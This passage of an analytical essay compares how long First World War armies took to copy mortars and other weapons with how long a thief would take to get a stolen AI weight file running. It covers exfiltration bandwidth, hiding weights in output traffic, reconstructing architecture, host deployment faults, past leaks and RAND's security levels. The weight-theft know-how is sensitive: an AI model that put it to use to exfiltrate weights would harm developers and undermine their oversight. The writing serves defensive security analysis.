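In the third quarter British factories made about half as many mortars as in the second and four times as many bombs. The army probably would not have let mortar production fall this much if it had been short mainly of barrels, although the drop may also have come from workshops changing over to new types.

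War diaries from that summer describe the shortage at the front. 14 Trench Mortar Battery joined the 9th Division on 6 July but could not go into the trenches because it had no ammunition. On 1 September the same division reported that it had no 2-inch bombs. On 5 September, less than three weeks before the Battle of Loos, the four batteries of the 7th Division with figures for that day had 388 rounds for 21 mortars, about 18 each. One battery had ten per mortar. Another unit of the division had more a week earlier, with roughly 800 rounds for eleven mortars.

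These counts are surprisingly low given that factories were making nearly 2,000 bombs a day, partly because most of the bombs had not been sent to France. From 4 July to 2 October Britain sent 39,068 mortar rounds there, less than a quarter of what it made in almost exactly the same months. Andrew does not explain the difference. Some rounds went to Gallipoli, and others were used for training and proof testing. Many of the rest may have been empty cases waiting for fuzes or filling, which factories could have reported as finished work, but this is a guess.

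The variety of mortars made matters worse, because a battery short of 1.57-inch bombs could not use 3.7-inch ones. According to 1914-1918-online, the army had seven types in service by May 1916, when it was trying to reduce the number.

Two batches of complete, working mortars show that the supply of ammunition determined how much use troops got from mortars they already had. The forty old coehorns that the French handed over in December 1914 went into battle at Neuve Chapelle the following March, after the army had found suitable ammunition "with considerable difficulty", in Andrew's words. (Weapons and Warfare describes a small unit using antique mortars as early as November, so the army must have found a few rounds sooner.) At Gallipoli, the Australian and New Zealand divisions received four modern mortars bought from Japan, which arrived in May 1915 with 2,000 bombs. The troops gave the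 mortars up when the bombs ran out, because they could have got more only by special order in Japan. For stolen weights, the counterpart of ammunition is computing hardware.

### The Stokes mortar

Wilfred Stokes, who ran an engineering firm in Ipswich, built the prototype of a much better mortar in January 1915. It was a smooth steel tube, closed at the bottom, with a fixed pin sticking up inside. The bomb carried its propellant in a shotgun cartridge at its tail. A soldier dropped the bomb down the tube, the cartridge struck the pin, and the bomb flew out. He didn't have to load a separate charge, fit a blank round or pull a cord, so a good crew could fire up to 40 bombs a minute.

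Few parts of the Stokes mortar were difficult to make. The U.S. War Department's *Stokes' Trench Howitzer, 3", Mark I* (1918), reprinted from the British handbook, lists the equipment as a barrel, a pair of supporting legs and a base. The pressure in the barrel was so low that the mortar needed no recoil system, and the makers could cut the steel bomb bodies from ordinary commercial tubing. An early service version weighed about 47 kilograms, a tenth as much as a medium minenwerfer.

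The authorities rejected Stokes's mortar in January and again in March. Andrew says this was because its bomb used the same kind of fuze as the 3.7-inch, which was already giving them trouble. *Who's Who*, an online biography of Stokes, instead reports a rejection in June, because the mortar could not fire the army's existing bombs. Andrew's account is more detailed, but it wrongly says Stokes applied in January to the Ministry of Munitions, which did not exist until later that year. There may have been three refusals. In both accounts the objection was to the ammunition, and nobody seems to have found much wrong with the tube.

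David Lloyd George, the Minister of Munitions, then watched a trial, and the Ordnance Board, the body that judged new weapons, agreed to reconsider. In August the government ordered 1,000 mortars, provided that somebody produced a satisfactory fuze. *Trench Mortar Development* misreports this order as 1,000 mortars issued in August, apparently from a misreading of The Long, Long Trail. Hogg's figure of a hundred minenwerfer may also have started as the number ordered.

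The Stokes bomb was difficult to fuze because it tumbled end over end. An ordinary impact fuze works only if the bomb lands nose first, and this one might land on its side or tail. Until a fuze that worked at any angle became available, the bomb needed a timer that would not start in the barrel. In the autumn of 1915 designers adapted the mechanism of the Mills hand grenade, in which a spring-loaded lever flies off when the thrower lets go, starting a short delay. In the Stokes bomb, a pin held the lever down instead of a hand. The shock of firing knocked the pin back, which freed the lever to fly up as the bomb left the barrel.

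Divided responsibility probably added to the wait. The Ministry had taken charge of new weapons that summer, but the Ordnance Board, the research department at Woolwich and the proving ground at Shoeburyness stayed with the War Office until November. According to 1914-1918-online, this split slowed the design and testing of new equipment in general, and the Stokes fuze was developed during those months.

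Factories delivered 304 Stokes mortars in the last quarter of 1915. The army formally accepted the weapon and its bomb in January 1916, and troops first fired the 3-inch version in battle on 16 February, at a position called the Bluff, south of Ypres.

A larger Stokes mortar came into action much sooner than the 3-inch. On 14 July 1915 the army ordered twenty 4-inch tubes for throwing gas, and 73 days later, on 25 September, 27 of these mortars were firing smoke at Loos. The army's workshops at Saint-Venant had assembled 10,000 smoke bombs for them from papier-mâché, tin and whatever else was available. The 4-inch worked in the same way as the 3-inch and was no easier to make. But its crews were not firing high explosive, so presumably a fuze that went off early was much less likely to kill them, and the army could accept a cruder one. The comparison is imperfect because 27 mortars for one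 battle are easier to supply than a thousand for general use. Still, the 3-inch came into action almost five months after the 4-inch, and the fuze is the most likely reason.

Production then rose quickly. In 1916 British factories made 3,133 of the 3-inch Stokes mortars and over 4.4 million high-explosive bombs for them, about 1,400 per mortar. Even then, ammunition limited their use. According to The Long, Long Trail, some commanders on the Somme were reluctant to send Stokes mortars forward with an attack because they would have had to take men out of the firing line to carry the bombs.

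### Germany's own output

German factories had Rheinmetall's drawings, its tools and men who had built minenwerfer before the war, so they did not have to work anything out from a captured specimen. According to Weapons and Warfare, the German Army had 160 minenwerfer in 1914, 1,684 by the middle of 1916 and about 17,000 by the end of the war. The article doesn't give a source for the later totals, but they broadly fit Encyclopedia Britannica's account, in which German troops were still using improvised mortars well after 1914 and the standard types appeared in very large numbers only from 1916.

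The German increase of 1,524 in a little under two years averages roughly 70 a month, or somewhat more allowing for losses. Hogg's hundred copies by Christmas 1914 would have required Woolwich to make about 56 a month, close to the average for the whole German industry, starting from one captured weapon and no drawings. From the middle of 1916 to the armistice, on the same figures, the German increase was more than 500 a month. The Germans lengthened the barrels and gave the light type a new carriage, but otherwise still made the weapon they had designed before the war.

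## How long other weapons took to copy

Britain's mortars are a single case, and an imperfect example of copying, because Woolwich probably never tried to reproduce the captured weapon. Armies acquired other weapons from each other during the same war, by capture or by agreement, and some of these cases have usable dates. In the fastest well-dated case, the Germans took 74 days to go from capture to combat, although they copied very little of what they had captured.

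### Garros's propeller and Fokker's machine gun

The best way to aim a machine gun from a small aircraft was to fix it in front of the pilot and point the whole aircraft at the target, but the propeller was usually in the way. Raymond Saulnier, an engineer at the French aircraft firm Morane-Saulnier, fitted steel wedges to the blades to deflect bullets that would have damaged them. Siotto writes that the pilot Roland Garros heard of Saulnier's tests in November 1914, visited him and then developed his own version with his mechanic.

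Garros shot down his first German aircraft on 1 April 1915. On 18 April ground fire forced him to land behind the German lines. He burned the aircraft, but the propeller survived, and the Germans sent it to their air service's inspectorate near Berlin.

The inspectorate wanted to copy the wedges, but trials indicated that they would not withstand German steel-jacketed bullets. It then invited aircraft makers to examine the propeller and lent one of them, the Dutchman Anthony Fokker, a Parabellum machine gun. On 19 and 20 May Fokker demonstrated an aircraft that could fire between its propeller blades. On 1 July the German pilot Kurt Wintgens used one to force down a French aircraft.

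Fokker's device, a synchronising gear, worked on a different principle from the wedges. The engine drove a cam (a turning part with a bump on it), which pushed a rod when the blades were clear of the gun's line of fire, and the rod worked the trigger. Each push fired a single shot if the gun had finished reloading, and otherwise had no effect. The gun had to fire the instant the rod moved, because even a slight delay could put a bullet into a blade. The Parabellum, unlike several common machine guns, could do this because it waited with a cartridge already in place and the breech closed.

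According to an authorised biography written in 1929, Fokker conceived, built and installed the gear in 48 hours. Siotto thinks this would have been very difficult, if not impossible, and historians now generally believe that Fokker's team, including the engineer Heinrich Lübbe, had started work before Garros came down. Franz Schneider, a Swiss engineer working in Germany, had patented a gear in 1913, and a German aviation magazine published the patent in 1914. Saulnier had also built one before he resorted to wedges, but it failed, mainly because the gun he had borrowed from the French Army was unsuitable for firing single shots on cue. Fokker's first gear followed Saulnier's patent closely and, like Saulnier's, took its drive from the engine's oil pump.

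So if Fokker's team copied anything, it was probably the patent and not the captured propeller, and the 74 days are the time they took to finish a project they had already begun. The capture may still have sped up their work by getting officials interested. The Prussian War Ministry had chosen not to pursue Schneider's patent, and Siotto argues that the idea made little progress until pilots needed to stop enemy aircraft. After Garros showed what a forward-firing gun could do, the German authorities were willing to lend a scarce gun to a manufacturer.

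Wintgens was also flying one of only five aircraft built for trials. The oil pump's drive shaft was too weak to work the gear for long, so Fokker's engineers redesigned it around a large cam wheel. They had to change the gun as well, because Parabellums were in short supply and the observers in two-seat aircraft needed them. Fokker eventually built 416 fighters of this family.

The British synchronising gear was a parallel invention that is easily mistaken for a copy of Fokker's. It closely resembled Fokker's first version because both sets of designers had followed Saulnier. Vickers put it into production in December 1915, five months after Wintgens's victory, but the British had no captured Fokker to take apart until April 1916.

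### French and Russian answers to the minenwerfer

The French Army faced the minenwerfer at the same time as the British and responded in much the same way. According to *French Trench Mortars I*, an article in a military-history newsletter, the troops first used old bronze mortars like the forty they gave to the British, loading them with iron spheres, tins of explosive or baskets of thirteen grenades. Gaston Gatard, a naval engineer, converted old 80-millimetre mountain guns to throw rod-mounted bombs of almost any size.

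Captain Jean-Fernand Cellerier noticed that the brass cartridge case of a French mountain gun fitted perfectly inside the empty body of a German 77-millimetre shrapnel shell. He fixed the shell to a block of wood and used it as a barrel. The weapon could throw a 1.8-kilogram bomb up to 300 metres. Like the rest of these weapons, it was a substitute for a minenwerfer, and it reused German scrap metal but not a German design.

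The French Army's standard medium mortar, the Dumézil, also fired bombs on rods. General Dumézil had more or less settled the design by June 1915, according to Encyclopedia Britannica, which traces this family of mortars to the Krupp gun. French designers, like the British makers of the 2-inch mortar, therefore ended up closer to the German design magazines had printed before the war than to the secret one the German Army was using.

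Russia used a modified Dumézil. Russian engineers may also have reproduced some German mortars, but without reliable dates or numbers we cannot tell how long that took. A faithful reproduction would have had a rifled barrel. Encyclopedia Britannica overlooked the rifled British 4-inch, so it could have missed another small batch, but it probably would not have missed a rifled mortar that the French or Russians made in large numbers.

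### Copies of a French heavy mortar

Several armies did copy a French mortar, the 240-millimetre heavy mortar that the Batignolles company of Paris introduced in 1915. The French Army first used it in a major battle on 25 September, in Champagne. It fired an 87-kilogram bomb, more than half of which was explosive. It could do the job of a heavy minenwerfer without rifling or a recoil system, the parts that were hardest to make. Instead, four fins kept the bomb pointing forwards, and a heavy timber platform absorbed the shock of firing.

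Germany already had a good heavy mortar, but the Engineer Committee that had ordered the original minenwerfer before the war also designed a 24-centimetre weapon on the French pattern. Encyclopedia Britannica describes it as copied "in principle". The Germans kept the smooth barrel and finned bomb but designed their own mounting, so the weapon falls somewhere between a reproduction and a substitute. The new mortar weighed about 590 kilograms and had a range of 1,500 metres. The 1916 version of the heavy minenwerfer weighed about 770 kilograms and threw a bomb of similar weight only about 900 metres.

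The German copy is hard to date. In March 1918 the American army in France reported on a 1916 minenwerfer that looked very much like the French mortar, but production of the Engineer Committee's design seems to have begun in 1917. These may have been two different weapons. German firms made about 700 of the committee's design and a more complicated version of it. It isn't clear when, or whether, they had a captured French mortar to work from.

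Austria-Hungary provides the clearest case of engineers copying a captured mortar in quantity. Its troops captured some French-designed 240-millimetre mortars from the Italians, and the steel firm Böhler made about 400 copies. As with the early British mortars, the ammunition caused problems. Austrian chemists struggled to recreate the original powder mixture, and the bombs scattered widely. The army called the copy the M.16, which suggests a date of 1916, but the dates of the capture and of first use are unknown.

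Skoda, the empire's best-known gunmaker, designed a 26-centimetre mortar as an alternative to copying the captured ones, according to Fandom's volunteer-written encyclopedia entry *26 cm Minenwerfer M 17*. It offered one version with a recoil system and one with a rigid barrel, and the rigid one was chosen because it was simpler to produce. Skoda, Böhler and a Hungarian factory built 300 in 1917 and 1918. The army may have wanted a new design because the copy was inaccurate, but that is a guess.

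### The 9.45-inch mortar

The British made the same French mortar under licence and called it the 9.45-inch, or the "Flying Pig". They could ask the French about tolerances and powder instead of guessing, so most of the time they took went into producing the weapon rather than finding out how it worked.

The date of the licence is unknown. The British decided in December 1915 that their heavy batteries would use the French mortar. The batteries began with French-made mortars, which *Trench Mortar Development* describes as unsatisfactory. They received the first thirty British-made ones in June 1916, about six months after the decision and between eight and nine months after the French mortar's first great battle.

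Andrew writes that the thirty mortars were available for the opening of the Battle of the Somme on 1 July but that the army did not use them, although it did use some of the French ones. He doesn't explain why. His article includes a photograph of an Australian crew on 2 August preparing to fire a heavy mortar, which may be one of the British-made weapons.

*Trench Mortar Development* lists another 200 mortars as delivered in December 1916. Andrew gives 200 as the production for the whole year, and the British made only 203 of the first model in all, so the December figure is probably a running total mistaken for a new delivery. Factories made 143,000 bombs in 1916, or about 715 per mortar, so manufacturers had evidently learned from the shortages of 1915. By the end of the war Britain had made 712 of the mortars.

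British changes to the design caused some of the delay, and a direct copy might have been quicker. French crews loaded the propellant for the long-barrelled model at the breech, in a brass case, whereas British crews put the charge down the muzzle and fired it with a rifle bolt, as on the earlier 4-inch. The British bomb was also lighter, at about 69 kilograms.

The United States entered the war in April 1917 and made what seems to have been a direct copy of the long-barrelled French mortar. The Americans had so much French help that the soldiers pictured in their manuals wear French uniforms. Even with this help, American factories produced the mortar so late that it probably never saw combat before the armistice in November 1918, 19 months after the United States entered the war. The Americans may have felt less urgency because their units could use mortars made in France.

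Italy seems to have moved faster. It adopted and manufactured the French design and had 510 of the mortars in service at the end of 1916, although some may have come from French factories.

These cases most closely resemble that of a thief with a complete weight file, who has little left to discover about the design. The British had the design and its makers were willing to help, but they still needed at least six months to get thirty mortars to their batteries. Stokes, who had invented his mortar, waited even longer to see it used. Woolwich's 51 days for a dozen 4-inch mortars was fast by comparison, but that was a much cruder weapon in a much smaller quantity.

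### Fast and slow cases

The intervals below start at the date of capture where there is one. For the British and German mortars, they start at the French mortar's first major battle, which probably makes them too long because the work may have started later.

| Original and copy | Starting date | First use | Interval | Number made | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garros's wedges, Fokker's synchronised gun | Capture, 18 April 1915 | 1 July 1915 | 74 days | 416 aircraft | Substitute |
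| French 240 mm, British 9.45-inch | French use, 25 September 1915 | Issue in June 1916 | 8–9 months | 712 | Modified reproduction under licence |
| French 240 mm, German 24 cm | French use, 25 September 1915 | 1916 or 1917 | 3–27 months | About 700 | Between reproduction and substitute |
| French 240 mm, American 240 mm | US entry into the war, April 1917 | Probably none | Over 19 months | Unknown | Reproduction with French help |
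| Captured 240 mm, Austrian 24 cm | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | About 400 | Reproduction |
| Captured 240 mm, Skoda 26 cm | Unknown | 1917 or 1918 | Unknown | 300 | Substitute |

These dates are too few to calculate a typical rate, and the one short interval is for Fokker's weapon, which wasn't really a copy. Fokker also had nearly every advantage. His engineers had probably started early, the aircraft and the gun already existed, and the gun used ordinary cartridges that Germany was already making. Because he had these advantages together, it is impossible to tell how much each one helped.

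Simpler weapons were clearly quicker to copy. Woolwich seems to have needed only about a month to copy the Indian Corps's mortar, which was a pipe on a stand. Designers also tended to drop the difficult parts when they could, as Skoda did with the recoil system.

Tools and factory space could matter more than access to the design. Austria-Hungary was Germany's ally, and one of its synchronising gears closely followed Fokker's. Even so, its first gears were not ready until late 1916. Its standard machine gun was badly suited to the job, it couldn't get enough German guns, and it was so short of precision tools that new fighters often went to the front unarmed. It had similar trouble with weapons of its own design. According to Fandom's *14 cm Minenwerfer M 15*, the army ordered 300 of these mortars in November 1916 and had received only 30 by the following spring. An engineer copying a foreign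 mortar in the same factories would probably have faced the same delays.

The table also leaves out most of the failures, because a copy that fails on the proving ground doesn't usually get a model number or a place in a museum. The German attempt to copy Garros's wedges is an exception, and people remember it mainly because of what Fokker did next. In June 1915 a two-seater from Schneider's company, apparently carrying his own synchronising gear, crashed on its way to the front, and no plans of the gear survive. If ten teams try to copy a weapon and historians write only about the three that succeed within a year, copying will seem to always work within a year.

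Some very quick copies must also be missing from the record, because soldiers who saw a neighbouring division's drainpipe mortar and made their own the following week had little reason to write down the date. But these were probably copies of very simple weapons, and the record probably also omits failed attempts to copy complicated ones. The recorded intervals are therefore more likely to be too short than too long for anything as complicated as a minenwerfer.

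## From a stolen weight file to a running model

A thief who copies a weight file can skip most of the work Woolwich had to do, because the copy is exact and nobody has to find steel or bore a barrel. The thief still has to move the file out of the developer's data centre, get it running, and check that it is running properly. Moving the file can take from two hours to several months. Engineers with the developer's documentation have had new models running within two weeks, though not always well.

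### Getting the file out

Transfer time is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection. Engineers measure connection speed in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, transferring it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in 2025, has about a trillion weights.

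| Connection speed | Time to move one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 3 months |

A developer can therefore gain a lot of time by limiting how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights. The American research organisation RAND (2024) recommends such limits in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study based partly on interviews with 32 experts. It recommends enforcing them in hardware, so that an intruder who takes over the software can't switch them off.

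The limits can be tight because the text that a model sends to its users is tiny compared with the weights. If 10,000 people use a model at once and each receives 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, the text comes to 16 megabits per second. A thief who could hide the weights in one per cent of that traffic would need about 19 months to move a terabyte.

A limit on output becomes weaker as more people use the model. By the same arithmetic, a million people using it at once would receive 1.6 gigabits of text per second, and a thief taking one per cent of that would have all the weights in less than six days. The developer could split the service across many sites and limit each one separately, but it also has to move the weights itself whenever it opens a new site or updates the model. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about output limits. Some thought they were extremely useful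 and would hardly affect legitimate use, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it.

A limit also doesn't protect copies kept elsewhere. In *Security*, a conference talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) said that developers' staff sometimes still had weights on their own research hardware and laptops, though she expected this to become rarer. A January 2026 paper also found that a thief could shorten the transfer by compressing the weights.

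### What the file reveals and what it leaves out

Someone with only a weight file, like a draughtsman with a captured mortar, can measure some things but has to guess others.

The file holds a series of tables, called tensors, usually with a name and a size for each. A contributor to the online forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* points out that one could infer quite a bit from these names and sizes. For example, if the first table has 100,000 rows and 8,000 columns, the model probably uses 100,000 different tokens and turns each into a list of 8,000 numbers. If the same group of tables then repeats 80 times, the model probably has 80 layers.

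But some steps of the calculation have no weights, so the tables don't show them. Between rounds of multiplication, a model applies an activation function, a fixed rule that changes each number. In the small calculation given earlier, inputs of 2 and 3 produced −2. One common activation function replaces negative numbers with zero, so the −2 would become 0. Another would turn it into about −0.24. Using the wrong function everywhere would probably ruin the output, although the contributor thinks language models are resilient enough that it might not.

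A thief could try the standard functions one by one and keep whichever gave the best answers. This works only if there are few unknowns, because ten choices with five options each make nearly 10 million combinations. An engineer could settle many of those choices separately, but a design with several unpublished ideas would be much harder to work out.

Another contributor estimates that rebuilding a model from named tables alone would take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how much of the design was new. That range is too wide to be very useful, and AI coding tools have since made this trial and error much easier. The contributor's example of Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, is more useful. Getting it to work properly took a fair amount of effort, even though people had a paper describing it and a faulty program to start from.

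The weights also come without the tokenizer (the table for converting text into tokens) and the inference code, which for a large model has to spread the arithmetic over many chips. The file doesn't include the prompt format, which marks where a user's message ends and the model's reply should begin. The model is trained with one set of markers and works badly with any other. The file also lacks the model's tools, the programs it can call to, for example, search the web or run code.

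But most thieves would not have to work from the weights alone. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because many more of the staff need to know it and an engineer can memorize it. The forum contributors also expect that anyone able to steal the weights could steal at least part of the code.

Sella Nevo, the RAND study's first author, goes further in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview about the study. Nevo accepts that a thief can't always work out the exact architecture from the weights and needs some knowledge of machine learning, but calls these "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights. Nevo is surely right about cost, since training GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million, but a problem that costs little to solve can still hold up all the work for a month.

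The same goes for a later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which says that a stolen weight file gives an adversary "immediate, deployable capability". The study is contrasting weights with stolen research ideas, which are useful only to someone who can train a new model, and "immediate" is fair in that comparison. But it also lists techniques for running models quickly and efficiently as a separate asset that developers might want to protect, so a thief who had only the weights would lack something valuable.

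### Other makers' chips

The numbers in a weight file are the same on any computer, but engineers tailor the programs that multiply them to a particular chip for speed. Code written for Nvidia's chips won't run on Google's or Huawei's without changes. The amount of memory on each chip also determines how many pieces the engineers must cut the model into and how often the pieces have to exchange results. Some models store their weights in a compact number format that only certain chips can multiply directly. On other chips, the software has to convert the numbers first, which takes extra time or memory and sometimes reduces accuracy.

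Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that techniques differ in how easily they carry over from one kind of hardware to another. Austria-Hungary had a similar problem with Fokker's synchronising gear. A thief with the same chips as the developer avoids this problem, but one with different chips would have to rewrite the most heavily optimised part of the software or accept a slow model at first.

### How soon outside companies run a new model

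Releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download, give a rough measure of how long it takes to get an unfamiliar model running. Dozens of companies, known as hosts, run these models on their own machines and charge for access, so they have a strong incentive to be quick.

According to *Born To Be Agentic*, a 2025 article from DeepLearning.AI, outside vendors offered Kimi K2 soon after its release. Moonshot released K2 Thinking in early November 2025, and by the 15th it could test the model at eleven outside hosts. So at least eleven companies were running a trillion-weight model for customers within two weeks.

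The fastest cases can understate how long the work takes. Plushcap, a website that tracks company blogs, lists a post by the host Fireworks AI announcing that a later model, Kimi K2.5, was live on 26 January 2026, the same week that Moonshot AI released it. But Moonshot explains in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, a post that accompanied the next version, that it gives hosts early access so they can test their systems before users arrive. If Fireworks had early access to K2.5, its engineers may have spent weeks on the job before the public release. On 10 February Fireworks published "The Benchmark Gap", a post about what it takes to ship K2.5, which suggests that the work continued after the model went online.

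### The same weights at different hosts

Moonshot began testing hosts because users complained that K2 worked worse on some than on others. It was most concerned about tool calls. To use a tool, a model writes a request in a fixed format, and the surrounding software reads it, runs the tool and returns the result. If the request is missing a field or has the wrong structure, the software can't process it.

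Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends the same 4,000 requests to each host and to Moonshot's own service, and compares the results. The table gives the percentage of tool calls in a valid format on 15 November 2025, for setups that Moonshot tested with both K2 Thinking and K2-0905, a version from that September. vLLM and SGLang are free inference programs that many hosts use.

| Setup | K2-0905 | K2 Thinking |
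|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| NovitaAI | 100% | 96.5% |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 86.9% |
| SiliconFlow | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| Chutes | 96.7% | 83.1% |
| vLLM | 76.0% | 87.2% |
| SGLang | 73.1% | 95.5% |
| AtlasCloud | 72.4% | 95.7% |
| Together | 72.0% | 84.6% |

About ten weeks after K2-0905's release, more than a quarter of the tool calls at some commercial hosts were still unusable. Hosts that ran one model well didn't necessarily run the other well, as DeepInfra's figures show.

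The low scores for K2-0905 are suspiciously close together. Six setups, including two hosts that Moonshot did not test with K2 Thinking, scored between 72 and 76 per cent. Two of the six were vLLM and SGLang themselves, and the other four were probably running one of these programs without a safeguard that Moonshot adds in its own service.

Moonshot also checked whether a host's model called a tool on the same requests as the official service. The score, called F1, is 2PR/(P + R), where precision (P) is the share of the host's calls that the official service also made, and recall (R) is the share of the official service's calls that the host's model also made. A model's output is partly random, so even the official service averaged 84 per cent when compared with itself on K2-0905, and Moonshot accepted any score above 80 per cent.

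Groq and Nebius fell short on this measure. Groq, which is known for speed, scored 69.5 per cent, although all of its calls were in a valid format. Nebius scored 50.6 per cent and produced only 544 valid calls, compared with 1,274 from Moonshot.

Some causes were trivial. Moonshot found that many odd results came from the wrong settings for choosing the next token. One of these settings, the temperature, controls how often the software picks a token other than the top-scoring one. K2 Thinking needs a temperature of 1.0, and a host that left it at another value would get worse answers from good weights.

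### Three faults in the prompt

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* gives an engineer's account of tracking down less obvious causes. The engineer ran K2-0905 on vLLM and put it through Moonshot's test. The official service had produced 1,286 valid tool calls, and this setup produced 218.

The largest fault was in the prompt format. K2 needs a marker at the end of the prompt to show that its own turn has begun. The template that came with the model added the marker only if vLLM passed it a particular instruction, but for security reasons vLLM dropped any instruction that the template didn't explicitly list. Without the marker, the model continued in plain text and often never called a tool, and no error message appeared. The engineer found the fault by building the prompts separately and feeding them in by hand, which made most of the failures disappear.

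A second fault involved empty messages. vLLM converted them into a small data structure, but K2's template expected ordinary text, so a scrap of code ended up in the middle of the prompt.

The third was in the labels that K2 attaches to its tool calls. If a conversation already contained labels in another system's style, K2 tended to copy that style, and vLLM then discarded otherwise valid calls. Users of Moonshot's own service never saw this because the service rewrites old labels before they reach the model.

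After Moonshot's engineers corrected the template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. In most of the remaining errors, the model called tools that the user had not offered in that request. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which blocks any token that would lead to a call for an unavailable tool. vLLM had nothing equivalent at the time.

So Moonshot had published the weights, the template and instructions, but the download still lacked parts of what made Moonshot's own service reliable, because those parts were in its servers. Moonshot probably didn't leave them out on purpose. A developer that had never planned to release a model would presumably have many more such parts.

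### Testing a model and proving a bomb

Moonshot's full set of tests is the nearest thing to proof firing. It takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. One test requires very long answers, because some faults, including those caused by storing the weights too coarsely, don't show up in short answers.

The thief has two advantages over the inspectors of 1915. Testing a model doesn't use it up, as testing a bomb does. And if the developer already sells access to the stolen model, the thief can buy access and compare its answers with the copy's, as Moonshot does to check its hosts. If the developer has not yet released the model, the thief has nothing to compare the copy with and might not notice that it performs worse than it should.

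Failure also does much less harm than it did with a bomb. A bad tool call wastes a few seconds, and the software can usually try again. Errors matter more in long tasks. If 83 per cent of calls are valid, as at the worst host for K2 Thinking, an unattended agent has only about a 2 per cent chance of making 20 calls in a row without an error. A soldier would be unwise to use a badly fuzed mortar, but someone who wants answers to questions can use a badly configured model from the first day.

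### How much slower a thief would be

The hosts had a published description of the model, sample code and a developer that wanted them to succeed. The engineer who repaired the vLLM setup worked directly with Moonshot's staff, who explained why the model wrote odd labels and changed the files on their side. A thief couldn't ask the developer anything, and other people wouldn't be working on the same model in public, so the thief would have to find every fault alone.

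On the other hand, the thief might be a large company or a government laboratory that already runs similar models, and might have stolen the code along with the weights. A former employee could fill in some of what was missing.

A thief with the code and the right chips would probably need a few days to a few weeks to get a conventional model to give sensible answers. Matching the developer's quality could take another month or two, judging by the hosts that still had trouble with K2-0905 after ten weeks. A thief with only the weights of a model built on unpublished ideas might need many months, or might never get it to work well. These are guesses based on open-weight models, since no one has published a timetable for a real theft. The first case seems much more likely than the last, because the weights are usually harder to steal than the code.

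### Leaks and thefts so far

RAND counts one certain leak of a leading model, and arguably a second. In early 2023 Meta announced LLaMA and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted the files publicly online. Hobbyists soon had the smaller versions running on laptops, but Meta had already published a paper and the inference code, so the hobbyists had little to work out.

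In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared on a public website, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Both leaks seem to have begun with people permitted to use the weights, so the leaks are poor evidence of what hackers can do.

No confirmed theft of a leading developer's weights seems to have become public since then. American security agencies attributed extraction campaigns to six Chinese companies in September 2026, but those campaigns involved distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

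The closest recent case is Fireworks AI, the host that did well in Moonshot's tests. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that intruders used the company's internal credentials in early October to get into customer accounts. The breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited number of accounts. Later that month an intruder got in again through an outside cloud provider.

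The phrase "incomplete models" is vague. Customers use hosts like Fireworks to adapt open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the intruders may have reached half-finished adaptations. Nothing in the company's statement suggests that they took a secret model from a leading developer. Even so, a host that runs models for more than 10,000 customers is an attractive place to look for weights.

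The intruders may not have wanted model weights. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that a well-known criminal group carried out the first breach for money, and that Fireworks connects its breaches with a wider wave of "LLMjacking", in which criminals hijack a company's paid access to AI models and resell it. Google's investigators have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. For a criminal who only wants to use a good model, this is far easier than stealing the weights, because the developer still runs the model.

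The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. An army that loses a mortar knows it is gone, but as SecurityWeek pointed out in 2024, an intruder can copy weights and leave without changing the original file. Nevo's example of a patient intrusion is the SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019. Attackers, probably from Russian intelligence, put a backdoor into updates for widely used software and had about 14 months of undetected access to American government departments and large firms. A thief could move a terabyte in that time at only 0.2 megabits per second.

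A victim might also keep quiet. Nevo notes that private companies often play down what hackers took, and governments tend to classify it.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorts defences into levels by the attackers they should be able to stop. Each level includes everything in the levels below it, and the top three also call for multiple independent layers of security, so that a thief who gets through one still faces the others.

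| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | – |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | – |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

At SL2, a developer implements ordinary security measures well and keeps all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems. At SL3, staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, which would have helped against leaks like those of 2023 and 2024. SL4 adds the limits on outgoing data. At SL5, the developer stores all weights, except those in use for customers, on a network with no outside connection.

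RAND's experts agreed about the lower security levels but much less about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some also wanted to keep the number of people with access to the weights in the low tens, which others thought unnecessary or impossible.

Developers don't publish their level, so outsiders have to estimate it. Thiergart, who helps lead a group of about 40 people preparing the industry for SL5, guessed in May 2025 that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few had perhaps begun SL4, and that some were much further behind. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote only that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels of their related scale for research secrets.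 A reasonable guess for late 2026 is that the better-protected developers are around SL3, with parts of SL4 in place.

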